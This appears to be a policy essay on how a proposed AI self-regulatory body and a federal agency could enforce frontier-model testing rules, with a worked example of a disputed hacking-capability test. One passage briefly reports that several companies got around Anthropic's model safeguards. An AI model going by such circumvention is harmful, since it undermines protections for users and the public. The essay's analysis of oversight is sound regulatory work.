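Google's plan to keep all audit reports confidential goes too far in one respect, because customers would learn nothing from them. For each model, the body could publish a page stating which version it tested, which dangers it covered, how many tasks it used, the margin of error and the official's decision. The page wouldn't help an attacker much, but it would let a hospital check whether the model it was about to buy had passed, and let outside researchers object if a pass rested on only 40 tasks.

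## What happens when a developer fails or breaks a rule

A developer can fail a test without breaking any rule, pass by lying, or pass honestly and learn a month later that its model is dangerous. If a regulator punished all three cases alike, developers would have a reason to hide bad results.

| Case | What the body could do alone | What should need the supervising agency |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails its tests | Run further tests, suggest fixes, agree on closer monitoring with the developer | Limit or block the release |
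| A developer hides or misreports something | Compare its reports with the evidence, retest the model, refer the case | Withdraw the model's clearance, ask a court for fines |
| Someone finds a danger after release | Retest the model, warn other developers, ask for a voluntary fix | Restrict or suspend the model |

The Washington Examiner article in favour of an AI body proposes a similar limit. The body could investigate and recommend action, but would not make the final decision on whether a company may sell a model.

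### Failed tests, false reports and late discoveries

Failing a test should not lead to a fine, since the developer submitted its model as the law required. In the Cato Institute article, Frazier suggests that a model with minor deficiencies could receive a provisional certificate and a deadline for fixing them. For example, if the safeguards on Northgate's model worked in English but not in Portuguese, Northgate could start selling the model in English and block Portuguese for a month.

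Lying deserves a harsher response, because the review depends on what developers hand over. Suppose the digital fingerprint shows that Northgate is selling a different version from the one it submitted. The agency should withdraw the clearance even if the new version may be safe, because nobody outside Northgate has tested it. Anthropic proposes banning intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required tests. It also proposes that fines for skipping tests or failing to report incidents increase with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

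The FRONTIER Act sets fixed maximums instead. Breaking its reporting duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Northgate, with annual revenue of $8 billion, takes in $1 million about every 66 minutes. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, which is less than half of Northgate's daily revenue, so it is sensible that the bill also makes wilful defiance a crime.

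Fines matter only if someone discovers the lie, and an employee is the most likely person to discover it. FINRA created a whistleblower office after it missed Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous reporting channels inside each company and forbid contracts that stop employees from reporting to the authorities. The agency should also seek a much smaller fine from a company that promptly reports its own mistake.

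A danger that appears after release may be nobody's fault, but it leaves the least time to act. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive on Fable 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". The letter that lifted the controls was little better, because it did not define criteria for reimposing them, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Secretary to lift an emergency order once the developer met the conditions stated in the order.

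Anthropic offers lawmakers a stricter limit, under which the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and never on its own view of the danger. This would protect developers from a hostile official. But if an intelligence agency learned of a danger that the evaluators had missed, officials would have to wait for someone to redo the assessment. An emergency power should let officials act on new evidence and explain their decision to a judge afterwards.

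### Thomas's enforcement plan

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI SRO. In his proposal, examiners would audit how a developer selects training data, trains its models and monitors them after release. They would be separate from the staff who design the tests, which seems wise because people who wrote a test will be slow to admit that it was faulty.

If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first look for a settlement that fixed the problem. The rare disputes they could not settle would go to a formal hearing. The developer could then appeal to the SRO's board (preferably without its industry directors), then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

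Settling first works well for poor record-keeping but is riskier when a launch is days away. A developer losing millions of dollars a day may accept demands unrelated to the failed test, and an examiner who wants to close the file may accept a weak fix. The agency should approve any settlement that affects a release and publish a summary of it.

In April, Thomas proposed letting the SRO itself suspend a model, fine the developer and, in extreme cases, bar it from operating. By July he expected the SRO to handle examinations and lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervising agency would concentrate on major violations that called for a large fine or the suspension of a model already on sale. He expects this division to arise naturally because the agency will have limited money and staff. Writing the division into the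 statute would be safer, given the courts' doubts about penalties imposed by private bodies.

The agency could also act directly against a developer at any time. Thomas thinks this would push the SRO to act first, much as the threat of an agency rule would push it to write its own rules. He would also give the SRO a legal duty to enforce and let the agency punish it for neglecting that duty.

### Whether rivals would police one another

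Thomas expects enforcement mainly because members will want the body to examine their competitors. Careful developers have the most to gain from this. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Once a rule binds everyone, a company that spends two months complying has good reason to report one that spends two days. Thomas adds that a handful of AI developers would be much easier to watch than the thousands of brokerage firms among which Madoff could hide.

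But members of a small group also have reasons not to report one another. A brokerage firm that reports another may never have to deal with it again, while Google would meet OpenAI at every board election and in every drafting committee, and could expect a complaint in return. A scandal at one company may also bring stricter rules for all, so the others may prefer to let it fix the problem privately. The NASD's market makers did police one another, but they did so by harassing dealers who offered customers better prices.

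Rivals also have limited access to one another's work. Google can attack an OpenAI model that is on sale, but it cannot read OpenAI's internal test results. Amazon and five other companies reportedly found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, which suggests that firms will look for flaws in one another's released models. Thomas's argument is therefore fairly strong for dangers that appear after release. It is weak for problems a developer conceals, because the body would have to rely on the developer's employees and its own examiners to find them.

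A developer could also time a complaint to ruin a competitor's launch. Before the body acts on a rival's claim, it should ask for a demonstration that its own staff can repeat. It should also examine every developer on a regular schedule, so that enforcement does not depend on complaints.

### A failed test disputed on day 28

Suppose Northgate's 30-day review begins on 1 June. On 26 June the model finishes its retest with the same hacking score as in the earlier example, 92 of 200 tasks. That is too close to the 50% line to pass.

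On 28 June Northgate contests the result. It has hired an outside expert with a security clearance, who may read the secret tasks but not describe them to the company. The expert reports that the testers accidentally left a password in the files of 15 tasks, all of which the model solved. Without those tasks, the score would be 77 of 185, or 42%, and the model would pass. The body's staff admit the mistake in five tasks and defend the other ten. Removing only those five would leave the score at 45%, and the model would still fail. To pass, Northgate needs the reviewers to remove at least 11 of the 15 tasks.

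Northgate's expert had no reason to look for faults in the tasks the model didn't solve. The reviewers should check those tasks, because some may have been impossible, and removing those raises the score. If the reviewers removed 11 tasks that were too easy and five that were impossible, the model would fail again.

Such disputes will probably be common at first. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that the science of testing frontier models is not settled, and recommends that a new body say plainly that its early results should be trusted only provisionally.

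Thomas gives no deadlines for his three appeals. If each took 60 days, Northgate's last appeal would end on 25 December. If the model would earn $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, waiting until then would cost Northgate nearly $1 billion in sales, compared with $77 million for a two-week wait.

The cost of a hold has to be weighed against the damage the model could do. If a serious attack would cost $10 billion, a two-week hold is worthwhile if releasing the model would have more than about a 0.8% chance of leading to one in that time. For a six-month hold, the chance over the six months would have to be above about 10%. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but a modest suspicion can justify two weeks much more easily than six months. The calculation also assumes that Northgate keeps the model on its own computers and can switch it off. If it published the weights, even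 one day of availability could do lasting damage, so an open-weight model should stay unreleased until the appeal ends.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would direct the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill would not direct the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. A judge in Northgate's case would need to weigh both harms.

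A fast review might run like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Northgate files its objection with the expert's evidence |
| 29 June | Three technical reviewers who did not write or run the test begin checking all 200 tasks |
| 30 June | A federal official issues a 14-day order with written reasons; without one, Northgate may release the model |
| 3 July | The government defends the order in a court that the statute names |
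| 5 July | The reviewers report, and the body starts a fresh set of 200 tasks |
| 10 July | The official hears both sides and decides |
| 14 July | The order lapses unless the court has extended it |

Suppose the reviewers throw out eight of the original tasks, and the model completes 88 of the 200 new ones. The combined score is 172 of 392, or 44%, and the larger number of tasks lowers the top of the margin of error to 49%. Northgate passes on 10 July, ten days late.

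During those ten days, the official could let Northgate sell the model to approved customers, such as banks looking for flaws in their own software. Frazier wants Congress to decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. The order's automatic end follows Anthropic's suggestion that provisional measures lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order could last three times as long.

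As in that bill, the Secretary should have to justify the order, but after a failed test the Secretary should have to prove only that the test was sound and that the model did not meet the published standard. Requiring proof of an imminent attack would make the test almost useless. If someone found the danger after release, the official could issue the 14-day order first, and the independent check and court case would follow on the same timetable.

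### Exclusion from the American market

When a brokerage firm is expelled, its customers can move to another firm. If developers had to belong to an AI body to sell frontier models in the United States, expelling one would take all of its frontier models off the US market at once, including those that had passed every test. Frazier points out that billions of dollars, years of research and a major American company's competitive position could depend on a private body's decision. Under the *Alpine* ruling, the agency would almost certainly have to review that decision before it took effect.

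Exclusion might not even make the public safer, because the developer would still have its models and could use them internally or sell them abroad, while the body would lose its regular access to them. A milder penalty, which Anthropic lists as an option, is to bar a developer from releasing new models until it corrects its violations. That would hurt a company whose competitors were about to launch, but hospitals and banks could keep using the models they already had.

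### Lawsuits against developers and the body

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits in return for accepting private oversight. California's SB 813 would give liability benefits to companies that a licensed organisation had verified. Under a related plan that Thomas calls "private governance", a company would lose its protection if the government decertified the body it belonged to, even if another member had caused the failure. Such an offer makes sense when joining is voluntary, but a compulsory body does not need it to secure developers' cooperation.

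Approval also proves too little about a model's safety to justify shielding its developer from liability. It covers one version of the model and the dangers that testers thought of, and it depends partly on information from the developer. If Northgate's approved model helped criminals shut down a hospital, a shield would leave the hospital to pay for damage that Northgate was better placed to prevent. Anthropic's framework says that compliance with federal rules should not create immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law.

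Congress should state clearly whether passing the tests protects a developer from lawsuits, because in medical regulation the answer has depended on the statute's wording. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. A year later it held that the agency's approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit by a woman who had lost an arm after an injection. Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. An AI statute could let a jury hear that a model had passed its tests without making that a complete defence.

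Lawsuits cannot replace testing, though. Thomas argues that developers will discount the risk of a catastrophe because they could never pay for one. Insurance would help only partly, since private insurers, according to Thomas, offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Liability should work better for moderate harms that a company can pay for.

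Courts have largely protected FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, from damages claims over their regulatory work. After a scoring error, the NASD wrongly told more than 1,800 people that they had failed its licensing exam. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit rejected their claims for damages. But in 2007 the Eleventh Circuit let an investor sue the NASD over advertisements that promoted a company's shares, because it considered the advertising business rather than regulation.

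An AI body would need similar immunity. A claim for $1 billion in lost sales would exceed four years of the $223 million budget in the earlier example, and testers who feared such a claim would be tempted to pass doubtful models. But the immunity should not cover bad faith, commercial work, or carelessness that let someone steal a developer's model. Disappointed developers would allege bad faith, so Congress should set a high standard for proving it. A developer that lost sales because of a broken test could receive a capped payment from the body's reserve without proving fault.

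If the body were immune and its approval also shielded developers, the hospital in the example would have nobody to sue, which is another reason to protect only the body from lawsuits.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given private verifiers hired by developers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Since verifiers would compete for clients, a shield would remove one of their few reasons to be strict. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would discourage leniency. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Congress could apply the same test to the body's senior staff, who would otherwise risk little by passing a dangerous model.
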